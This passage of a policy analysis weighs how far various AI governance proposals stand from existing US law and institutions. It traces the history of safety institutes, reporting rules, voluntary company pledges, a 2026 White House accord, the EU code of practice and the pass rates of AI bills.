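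A new statute that creates a new agency is further from existing structures. LawAI examined a comprehensive system for tracking and licensing advanced chips and the training and release of frontier models, and concluded that it would almost certainly need new legislation. According to a finding in a bill before the U.S. Congress, witnesses told a Senate subcommittee in September 2023 that the government might lack the authority to respond to extreme risks from general-purpose models.

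A treaty also needs the consent of other governments. In the United States, it needs the support of two thirds of the senators present and often a statute to carry it out. A treaty can still use existing organisations. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes one under which an international network of AI safety institutes would supervise audits of developers above a set level of computing power.

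In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos (2023) describe a similar range of options for states, which can apply existing international bodies and norms to AI, adapt them, create a new body on an old model, or invent a new kind of body. Maas and Villalobos observe that recent trends push states towards the first two, and that the United States increasingly prefers nonbinding agreements to treaties. A government that wants international cooperation can therefore often choose something much closer to current practice than a treaty, but it gets a weaker commitment.

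The steps are ordered by how much new legal authority each requires, which does not always match how politically difficult they are. Amending one clause of a federal statute and creating a federal agency both go through the House, the Senate and the president, so a bill to create a popular agency could pass more easily than an unpopular amendment.

### How far can officials stretch an old statute?

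Officials who want to avoid a vote in Congress often look for authority in statutes that Congress passed for other purposes. For four decades, the Chevron doctrine gave them some help by requiring courts to accept an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court abandoned the doctrine in June 2024. According to SCOTUSblog's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, courts must exercise independent judgment about whether an agency has stayed within its authority, and may not defer to the agency simply because a statute is ambiguous.

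Suppose the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, decided that releasing an untested AI model was unfair. Under Chevron, its lawyers might have won in court by showing that this was a reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but now they would have to persuade the court that it was the best reading. Congress can reduce the risk of defeat in court by writing the power into law. After the Supreme Court overturned Chevron, New Lines Institute (2024) recommended a federal AI agency with explicit authority and enough flexibility to keep up with the industry.

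The major questions doctrine is a further limit. It requires "clear congressional authorization" for executive actions of extraordinary economic and political significance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026). Courts are especially suspicious when an agency finds a sweeping new power in an old statute. The Supreme Court has used the doctrine to stop the executive from cancelling student loans under a power to "waive or modify" their terms.

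The Court returned to the major questions doctrine in February 2026 in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. President Trump had imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 statute that lets the president "regulate" imports in an emergency. No earlier president had used it for tariffs. The Court ruled against the tariffs six to three, but only three justices relied on the doctrine. The other three in the majority thought the ordinary meaning of "regulate" was enough. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) concludes that the doctrine now looks more tenuous.

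For AI policy, the justices' disagreement about foreign affairs may matter most, because presidents often justify AI controls on national security grounds. SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026) reports Chief Justice Roberts's view that neither emergency powers nor foreign affairs are exempt from the major questions doctrine. The three dissenters, according to *Meltdown in the Major Questions Doctrine*, would exempt foreign affairs. The remaining three justices did not rely on the doctrine, so neither view had a majority.

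*Meltdown in the Major Questions Doctrine* also describes a four-factor test: whether the executive is using an old statute in an unorthodox way, whether it has claimed the power before, whether it is acting outside its usual field, and whether the wording is little-used or cryptic. Biden's reporting requirement would probably have done fairly well on this test. The Commerce Department had long used the same section of the Defense Production Act to survey defence-related industries, and had surveyed the AI sector in 1994. But each of those surveys was a one-time request, while the 2023 order required reports indefinitely, which LawAI considers unusual.

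A licence based on the same Act would be much harder to defend. The Act let the president allocate scarce materials, so in theory the government could have reserved advanced chips for developers that met its safety conditions. LawAI describes this as an unprecedentedly aggressive use of a power that had not been used since the end of the Cold War. Lawfare considered three possible legal bases for compulsory vetting of AI models and quickly dismissed all but the Defense Production Act. That Act also needs periodic renewal, and the 2019 renewal ran only until September 2025, so a policy that depends on it can lose its legal basis if Congress does nothing.

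A proposal that breaches the Constitution is far from existing law in a way that an ordinary majority in Congress can't fix. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, probably covers the algorithms behind AI models but not the weights. It treats government secrecy rules for AI research, and limits on releasing models openly, as prior restraints, which are restrictions that apply before anyone publishes and which American courts rarely allow. The paper finds an administrative precedent for secrecy rules in the Atomic Energy Act, but that precedent would not resolve a conflict with the Constitution.

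### Scoring five proposals

The table below is illustrative, and other people could reasonably score several cells differently. It treats each proposal as one for the United States federal government at the end of 2026. "Low" means that existing arrangements are enough, "medium" that they cover part of what the proposal needs, and "high" that the proposal needs something largely new. For veto players, "low" means that the proposal needs no vote in Congress, "medium" that it needs an ordinary statute, and "high" that it needs a treaty as well.

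| Proposal | Legal authority | Body to do the work | Duty beyond current practice | Veto players | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company audits promised voluntarily | Low: a promise needs no statute | Low: companies can hire private auditors | Low: each company agrees its own terms | Low: only the company must agree | Low: none must join |
| Disclosure law | Medium: an older statute has supported some reporting | Low: the Commerce Department has collected similar reports | Low: leading developers already publish many test results | Medium: House, Senate and president | Low: none must join |
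| Mandatory outside audits | Medium: existing powers cover information better than auditors' access | Medium: federal testers could set standards but would also have to supervise auditors | Medium: auditors could inspect what companies now keep private | Medium: House, Senate and president | Low: none must join |
| Training licence | High: almost certainly needs new legislation | High: no federal agency licenses training runs | High: developers must wait for permission | Medium: House, Senate and president | Low: one country can license alone |
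| International moratorium | High: needs a treaty and a statute to carry it out | High: no body inspects training runs across borders | High: developers must stop above the limit | High: two thirds of the Senate, plus a statute | High: countries with frontier developers must join |

The scores depend on when the proposal is assessed. Several leading developers promised outside audits under a White House accord in 2026, so a law requiring audits would now add less to their duties than it would have a year earlier.

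Each of these five proposals scores at least as high as the one above it in every column, and higher in at least one, so their order is the same however the columns are weighted. That is partly because the list contains familiar proposals that become more demanding in every respect from top to bottom, but many real measures don't fit this pattern.

### Little new law, heavy demands

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to stop foreign nationals from using its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), this was the first time the government had enforced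 export controls on access to an AI model.

The order took the form of an "is informed" letter from an existing office and needed no vote in Congress. On the scale above, it would score low for the body, veto players and other countries, high for the duty, and medium for legal authority, which lawyers dispute. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a person who uses a model over the internet never sees its weights or source code, and that regulators have traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside export controls. The government might reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Rozenshtein thinks the legal basis is plausible, but notes that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted whether existing law went that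 far.

Compared with mandatory outside audits, the letter needed less new machinery and fewer people's consent but demanded much more of the company. Adding up the scores would not settle which was further from the status quo, because the ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers for the labels. If low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 3, the audits total 9 and the letter 8. If high counts as 5 instead, which keeps the labels in the same order, the audits stay at 9 but the letter rises to 10.

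The same problem arises with legislation. Congress could write a six-month ban on training runs above a certain size in a few lines. The government would need a way to detect violations, but few additional rules. A licensing system would need application procedures, safety standards, expert staff and an appeals process. Measuring distance by the number of new rules and offices would put the ban closer to existing law, even though the ban would stop work that a licence might allow.

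Legal labels can also understate what a government demands. HSF Kramer argues that the June controls made the voluntary review framework less voluntary, because companies now have reason to fear a sudden order if they decline to take part. Scoring the framework only on its text would miss that pressure.

California's SB 1047 is hard to classify for another reason. SammyDMartin and colleagues counted it both as a step within Cooperative Development and as close to a moratorium. Both descriptions can be right, because a duty to provide evidence that a model is safe adds some work before release if ordinary tests can supply that evidence, but prevents release altogether if no available test can.

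A bill of this kind should therefore have two scores for the duty it creates, one for each assumption about what safety tests can show. Its category also affects how to interpret the support it won. If the bill belongs to Cooperative Development, that support is evidence that Cooperative Development is feasible, but if it was close to a moratorium, the support suggests that a moratorium is less remote than it looks. Researchers therefore need to fix the category in advance, as with the distance score.

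### Costs and capacities

A method from climate research deals with heavy demands more directly. Jewell and Cherp (2020), in *On the political feasibility of climate change mitigation pathways*, ask whether the world can keep warming below 1.5°C. They divide that goal into specific actions, such as closing coal power stations. For each action, they consider when and where it would happen, what burden it would place on people and organisations, and whether those involved could bear it.

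Costs include lost votes and jobs as well as money. Capacity is both economic, such as funds to compensate those who lose out, and institutional, meaning a government's ability to carry a policy through against opposition. A policy with large costs can still go ahead if capacity is also large. Germany depended heavily on coal and had a sizeable mining industry, but its government negotiated an exit plan and committed at least €40 billion to affected communities.

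Jewell and Cherp support the method with research on the Powering Past Coal Alliance, whose members promise to phase out conventional coal power. Most members had power stations older than 35 years, got less than 20 per cent of their electricity from coal, and had relatively high incomes and transparent governments. China's coal stations were 12 years old on average and supplied about 70 per cent of its electricity. More than 50 countries, cities and states had joined in 2017, but their pledges covered less than 1 per cent of the future emissions expected from existing coal stations.

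An AI moratorium could attract signatures in a similar way. Countries without frontier developers could join while giving up little, so a long list of members would be little evidence of whether the United States or China would agree. The method also shows what we miss if we judge the June letter only by its legal form. Anthropic could survive 18 days without worldwide access to two models, but a year might have been much harder. A longer ban would probably have hurt the government more too, since Rozenshtein notes that it could shake confidence in the American AI industry.

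Distance still matters in this approach, because new agencies and unfamiliar duties cost money and take political effort. But the same distance can be a much bigger obstacle for some governments than for others. A rich country with experienced regulators could set up a licensing office much more easily than a poor country without them, even if their existing laws were identical.

The method also relies on precedents. Researchers can plot each country's costs against its capacity, mark the countries that have adopted a policy, and draw a rough frontier around them. A new proposal looks more feasible if it falls inside that frontier, but the comparison must account for differences in circumstances. Jewell and Cherp criticise scholars who cite the rapid growth of nuclear power in France and Sweden in the 1970s and 1980s as proof that other countries could do the same today. Similarly, the June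 letter is a precedent for a short order against one American company, but a much weaker one for a permanent licensing system.

Strong motives can occasionally make up for low capacity. Most countries that introduced nuclear power had economies worth more than $50 billion, but Pakistan, motivated by India's nuclear bomb programme, built a nuclear power station when its economy was worth only $13 billion. Jewell and Cherp consider such cases rare and deliberately give motives less weight than costs and capacities. This weighting may suit AI policy less well, since military rivalry is one of the main reasons governments give for intervening.

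Researchers studying coal could compare dozens of countries by income, the age of their power stations and the quality of their government. AI policy has no equivalent data yet. Developers rarely publish what compliance costs them, and too few governments have tried licences or compulsory audits for anyone to draw a reliable frontier.

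## How did safety institutes, reporting rules and voluntary commitments arise, and did they last?

Governments have been making rules for advanced AI for only about three years. That is too short for the kind of comparison Jewell and Cherp made between coal-burning countries, but long enough to check what happened to the structures SammyDMartin and colleagues relied on when they ranked Cooperative Development first. Safety institutes, federal reporting requirements and voluntary commitments all existed in 2024, and officials in London and Washington had set them up without a legislative vote.

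### The safety institutes

In April 2023 the British government announced a taskforce on advanced AI models with £100 million in funding. That November, during an international summit at Bletchley Park, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak relaunched it as the AI Safety Institute. The institute is part of a government department, so ministers could create it without Parliament. Parliament passed no law giving it powers, so it cannot compel a company to hand over a model and tests only what developers agree to show it.

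After winning the general election of July 2024, Labour could have closed the AI Safety Institute without a vote, but kept funding it. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and put more weight on crime and national security. Companies still make agreements with the institute. Microsoft announced one in May 2026, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*.

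The American institute began even faster. The Biden administration announced it on 1 November 2023, two days after the president signed Executive Order 14110, and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Congress had not authorised it. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to new models before and after release, although no law required it.

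The institute survived President Trump's revocation of Biden's order in January 2025. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and criticised regulation "used under the guise of national security". Its core work stayed largely the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. It still evaluates frontier models for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new testing agreements. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated theirs, and CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed.

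More companies were taking part than under Biden, but the institute had become less stable and less open. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the job of director after four days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and by November 2026 the head of NIST was filling in, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The administration had renamed the institute again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The institute had stopped publishing its research, and its $10 million budget was about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

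In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the institute's senior officials would transfer to the White House because coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor. Some critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that politicians will soften the institute's findings, while others expect it to gain influence and money. Either way, outsiders can no longer read its results, so it does less for public accountability than it did in 2024.

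Members of both parties have tried to establish the institute in law. A Senate committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act by voice vote in 2024, but the bill was not enacted. Two Democrats and two Republicans reintroduced it in February 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, argued that it was unhealthy for every administration to start a new agency. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told Obernolte's committee that the administration also wanted to establish the institute in law, as MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports.

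The House science committee approved Obernolte's bill unanimously in June 2026. It left open the institute's budget and the number of technical experts it could hire, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year, which Obernolte called insufficient. He proposed raising this to $100 million and removing the bill's cap on experts, but withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right figures. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles for AI regulation that include a federal testing role, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). By December Congress had not enacted any of these bills.

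A bill that writes an existing office into law is very close to the status quo, and no member of the House committee voted against this one. Tsebelis's point that players do not bother with small gains may explain the delay. The institute operates whether or not Congress acts, so legislators gain little by hurrying. They can also use a popular provision to help pass a contested one. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes a draft of nearly 270 pages in which Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan included the same measure. The draft would also stop states from regulating the development of frontier models, which is much more divisive.

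The international network of institutes has even less legal basis. Governments at the Seoul summit in May 2024 declared that they intended to form one, and officials from nine countries and the European Union held its first meeting in San Francisco that November. The declaration needed no ratification, and members have committed to little beyond cooperating on research and testing methods. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes that the network supervise audits of developers, which would require powers that its members have never given it.

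### The federal reporting rule

Executive Order 14110 went further than the institutes by compelling companies to act. Section 4.2, in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from developers of the most capable models. Until the department chose its own criteria, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Developers had to report their training plans, how they protected model weights from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

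The reporting rules needed no new vote in Congress because the Defense Production Act already allowed the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. According to the Federal Register (2024), the Commerce Department held that AI fell within that purpose because arms makers and cybersecurity firms were starting to use AI models. The government therefore needed to know which models existed, whether they were reliable and whether an enemy could sabotage them. The department sent companies a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024, 88 days after the order.

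In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule that would have required companies to report every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the following six months. A company that no longer met the criteria could have stopped only after filing seven quarterly reports with nothing new in them. Public comments closed on 11 October. The department had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the proposal went no further. Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. He still cited it as the basis of policy in *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025).

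Finishing the rule would probably not have saved it. Revoking an executive order does not repeal a final rule, so the new administration would normally have had to propose a repeal and take comments. But the Congressional Review Act lets Congress cancel a recent rule by simple majorities, without a filibuster, if the president agrees. Any final version would have been recent enough to qualify, and Republicans controlled both chambers. To avoid that risk, the department would have had to finish the rule before the date it actually published the draft.

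### The June 2026 order on advanced AI

The Trump administration returned to the subject in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model proved very good at finding and exploiting serious flaws in software. According to the National Law Review, by early May officials were considering a system in which some frontier models would need government clearance before release. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, compared this system to the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines.

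The proposal soon became much weaker. In late May the White House invited executives to a signing ceremony, then abruptly cancelled it. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributes the cancellation to overnight pressure from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser. Trump signed a nearly identical text, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. Earlier drafts had reportedly let the government examine a model for 90 days. The final version cut this to 30 days, which Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* calls the most significant change.

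The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer that chooses to take part gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and works with the government to choose those partners. Under one clause, nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit.

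A full system of review before release would let officials see a model, judge it and stop its release if it failed. The June order allows only the first two steps, and only with the developer's consent. Its tests cover cyber capabilities but not biological weapons or loss of human control. Five developers already had testing agreements with the American institute. The order added a role for the National Security Agency, a threshold for covered models and a government say in who gets early access.

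Biden's order required companies to report on their models but not to hand them over before release. Trump revoked that order, but his own later order moved closer to pre-release review. Under it, companies can hand over the model itself, though they can refuse.

It is hard to know how the White House's voluntary AI testing framework works in practice. The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was finished, but Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that officials had not disclosed the document, the metrics or the date when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

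The clause against licensing also gives developers limited protection, because it only restricts what officials can do under that section of the order. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export control law to restrict foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised at the Biden White House to test their models internally and with outside experts, share information about risks, and develop technology for detecting AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined that September. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, as the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

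FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* reviews the early evidence on compliance. Google and Salesforce published updates on their progress. In summer 2024, MIT Technology Review found some progress on red-teaming, cybersecurity, research on social risks and watermarks for AI-generated content, but more work to do on disclosing what systems could do and giving outsiders a way to report problems. Progress in those two weaker areas would have helped the public check whether companies were keeping their other commitments.

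Even the progress companies made is hard to credit to the pledge, because they may have done the same work without it. After the 2024 election, FedScoop asked all sixteen signatories whether they would keep their promises, and only some explicitly said they would. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Companies that didn't commit publicly may still have kept their promises, but no official was responsible for checking.

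At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries made a more specific pledge. They promised to publish frameworks stating what level of severe risk they would consider intolerable and how they would stay below it. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Most of the leading American developers published a framework by the deadline, the Paris summit in February 2025, but several other signatories did not.

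Anyone can check whether a company has published a safety framework, but it is much harder to check whether the company follows it, because the company judges whether it has crossed its own thresholds and can rewrite them later. The promise to publish frameworks has still lasted better than most, because California and New York later passed laws requiring large developers to publish them. Legislators there could draw on a practice that many of the affected companies had already accepted.

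### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI in general. The text takes up a single page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that it expects of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

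- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether they work.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees the system and receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor.

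These promises go beyond those of 2023, which included neither a standing auditor nor a board committee. But the accord creates no legal duty, and Trump described it only as "morally binding". The accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose who examines it and largely how. The leaders of Microsoft and AMD attended the White House meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

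The signatories also disagree about what comes next. The accord mentions that its measures might one day become laws or regulations. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, treats the accord as a turn away from the June order and towards self-policing. That may be right about the administration's mood, but the June framework lets the government examine how dangerous a model's hacking abilities are, while the accord concerns whether a company's own controls work.

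On 3 December the White House announced dates for some of these steps, listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance. A company can therefore hire its auditor a month before it has to have any standards to audit. Nobody has announced a penalty for missing either date.

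Consumer protection law may provide a little enforcement, since the Federal Trade Commission already applies it to companies' claims about AI safety, according to the National Law Review. A signatory could face a case for falsely advertising a clean audit, but probably not for dismissing its auditor without saying so. The administration's position may also matter. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump created in October to coordinate AI policy, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

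### A voluntary code backed by binding law

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but the EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies whether or not they sign the code. Providers of general-purpose models must document them and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect their models against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025. The code, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, shows companies one way to meet the duties.

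Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while those that do not sign must show this in some other way. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both still have to obey the Act. From August 2026, the Act allows the Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

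If Meta withdrew from the White House accord, by contrast, it would only have fewer promises to keep. Withdrawing from a promise has much milder consequences for a company when no legal duty remains afterwards.

The European Union's AI Act took far longer, from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to its entry into force in August 2024, because the European Parliament and the member states' governments had to agree on a text. Legislators added the rules for general-purpose models only during the negotiations. The same procedure now makes the rules harder to remove. In November 2025, when the Commission wanted to delay the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, it had to propose an amendment and seek the agreement of the Parliament and the governments.

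### Does quick enactment mean easy reversal?

The table compares how these measures began with who could end them.

| Measure | Who created it | How quickly | Who could end it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British institute | Ministers | About six months after the taskforce | Ministers | Operating under a new name |
| American institute | Commerce Department | Two days after Biden's order | Commerce Department | Operating under its third name, without a permanent director |
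| Federal reporting duty | President, using an older statute | First survey after 88 days | President | Gone since January 2025 |
| June 2026 review framework | President and agencies | About two months | President | Finished in August, with no text public by September |
| White House accord | President and six companies | Signed at one meeting | Each company, for itself | First deadlines at the end of the month |
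| EU code and the duties behind it | Experts, under a law passed by EU legislators | More than four years from the first proposal | Companies can leave the code, but only legislators can end the duties | In force |

An official who can create a measure alone can usually end it alone. This makes an executive order quick to issue but also legally easy to revoke. The same applies to a promise that a company makes by itself.

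But an official also has to want to end a measure. British ministers could have closed their institute as easily as Trump revoked the reporting duty, and the American institute was just as easy to close, yet both survived a change of governing party. One likely reason is that the reporting duty burdened companies and belonged to an order that Trump had promised to repeal, while the institutes required nothing of anyone who did not volunteer. The American institute also gained supporters. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the institute more money and backing, which is the kind of support that Pierson's theory predicts.

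The institutes may also have survived because new governments could rename them, replace their directors and give them new priorities without closing them. The American institute survived, but its testing programme grew while its public reports stopped, so it makes more sense to judge durability for each function than for the organisation as a whole. The evidence covers only one change of president and one change of British government, so it can show that quick measures sometimes last, but not how often.

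A policy that can be enacted quickly may be worth pursuing even if it is easier to reverse. The chance that a policy is in force after a change of government is the chance that it is enacted multiplied by the chance that it survives. Suppose, for illustration, that an executive order has a 50 per cent chance of enactment and a similar statute has a 10 per cent chance. Each new president has a 60 per cent chance of wanting to end the policy, and one who does can always revoke the order but succeeds in ending the statute only a tenth of the time. After one change of president, the order has a 20 per cent chance of being in force and the statute has about a 9 per cent chance.

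The order then has a 40 per cent chance of surviving each change of president, and the statute a 94 per cent chance. After one change, the order is still more likely to be in force, at 20 per cent against 9.4 per cent. After two changes, the statute is slightly ahead, at 8.8 per cent against 8 per cent. On these numbers, the order is the better choice for someone who expects the greatest danger within a few years, and the statute is better for someone worried about the longer term.

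The calculation omits two possibilities that the record suggests are important. A revoked policy can return in another form, as early government access to models did in June 2026 under the president who had revoked Biden's order. A quick measure can also affect the chance that a slower one is enacted. The Seoul frameworks probably made state legislation easier because companies were already writing such frameworks, but the American institute's survival without a statute may have made Congress feel less need to pass one.

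### What this does to a ranking based on 2024

SammyDMartin and colleagues published their ranking in December 2024, a month after Trump's election. Trump had already promised to repeal Biden's order, as FedScoop reported in November, so the federal reporting requirements the ranking relied on were clearly at risk. They were gone within two months. A proposal for quarterly federal reports would have extended an existing duty in December 2024, but by February 2025 the same proposal would have had to create a new one.

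Other proposals moved closer to existing practice. Two companies took part in government testing before release in 2024, and five did by May 2026. Six leading companies have now promised outside audits. A ranking of proposals by their distance from the status quo can go out of date quickly when the status quo depends on executive orders and company promises.

This history weakens one argument for ranking Cooperative Development so high, although it doesn't show that the ranking was wrong, since the other two strategies would still require much larger changes. The arrangements in place in 2024 reflected what one administration and a group of willing companies had agreed to, which is poor evidence of what the next administration would accept. A measure's survival under an unsympathetic successor is better evidence. By that standard, the case for voluntary government testing is stronger than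 in 2024, because presidents from both parties have now supported it, while the case for compulsory federal reporting by executive order is weaker.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, with 56 seats in the Senate. That is too few to end a filibuster or override a veto without Republican votes, so Trump's June order could easily last until the next president takes office in 2029. Trahan is rewriting a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand the reporting of safety incidents and require audits of AI systems that help build new models. If it passed, the law would require companies to do some of what they now do voluntarily, and a new president could not revoke that requirement alone.

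## What does the record of AI bills and laws show?

Officials can set up a testing institute or accept a company's promise without a legislature's approval. Most binding duties on AI developers need a statute, and most bills that would create such duties fail. To test how well AI models predict policy outcomes, *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) drew on official records of 82,967 bills from the six Congresses since 2015. Congress had enacted 14 of the 558 bills that concerned AI, or 2.5 per cent.

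Most bills on other subjects fail too. The totals in LegiScan's *US Congress Legislature* add up to 99,204 measures over the same six Congresses, of which 1,788 (1.8 per cent) completed the process. The two sources count slightly different things, and with only 14 successes among the AI bills, the gap between the rates could easily be due to chance. But there is no sign that Congress treats AI bills more harshly than others. The latest of the six Congresses sits until 3 January 2027, so a few more may pass.

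State legislatures enact a larger share. In 2025 they enacted 144 of 1,208 AI bills, or about 12 per cent, according to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*. In 2024 they enacted 99 of 634, or nearly 16 per cent. The number of laws rose by almost half, while the share of bills enacted fell. Other trackers report different totals because they define AI laws differently. Babwah Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counts 159 laws for 2025.

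### What the totals hide

Legislators often introduce the same bill in both chambers, so a simple count of bills includes the same proposal twice. New York's RAISE Act was both Assembly Bill 6453 and Senate Bill 6953. If every one of the 558 federal bills were one of an identical pair, there would be 279 proposals, and 14 laws would mean a success rate of 5 per cent. Sponsors also reintroduce failed bills in the next Congress, so one proposal can add several failures to the count.

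A bill can also become law inside another bill, as what political scientists call a "hitchhiker". Casas, Denny and Wilkerson (2020), in *More Effective Than We Thought*, found that more Senate bills become law as parts of House laws than on their own. Volden and Wiseman (2024), in *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate*, found that 36 Senate bills that got past committee became law inside larger packages in the 2017–18 Congress, and 102 did in the 2021–22 Congress. The defence authorisation bill is a common vehicle because Congress passes one every year.

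The count of 14 probably understates how much AI legislation Congress has enacted, because it goes by each bill's own final status and so misses bills that became law inside other measures. The Center for Effective Lawmaking's *Effective Lawmaking Behind the Scenes* reports that more bills now become law this way than on their own, but that the pattern varies a lot between policy areas, so it would be wrong simply to double the figure.

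Trivial measures distort the totals in the other direction. MultiState sorted the 144 state laws of 2025 by what they require:

| Type of law | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No mandate, such as a study task force | 27 | 19% |
| Duties on public bodies only | 22 | 15% |
| Limits on deepfakes | 67 | 46% |
| Specific duties on private AI developers or deployers | 28 | 20% |

Most of the 28 laws in the last row are narrow, often covering a single profession or use. Only two, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, are safety laws for frontier developers.

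The table covers only bills that passed. Nobody appears to have sorted the roughly 1,060 failures in the same way, so the table can't show whether modest bills were more likely to pass than demanding ones.

Some bills also move closer to existing law before they are enacted. Texas's broad AI bill, TRAIGA, originally placed many duties on private companies, but by the time it passed in 2025, most of those duties applied only to public bodies. Whether a researcher records it as an easy success for a modest bill or a success for an ambitious one depends on which version they score. Comparing similar bills closely, including what legislators removed from them, is more informative than counting how many passed.

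### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California offers the best comparison because the same senator, Scott Wiener, wrote two frontier AI bills that went to the same governor a year apart. The first, SB 1047, applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, write a safety plan and be able to shut it down completely. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained.

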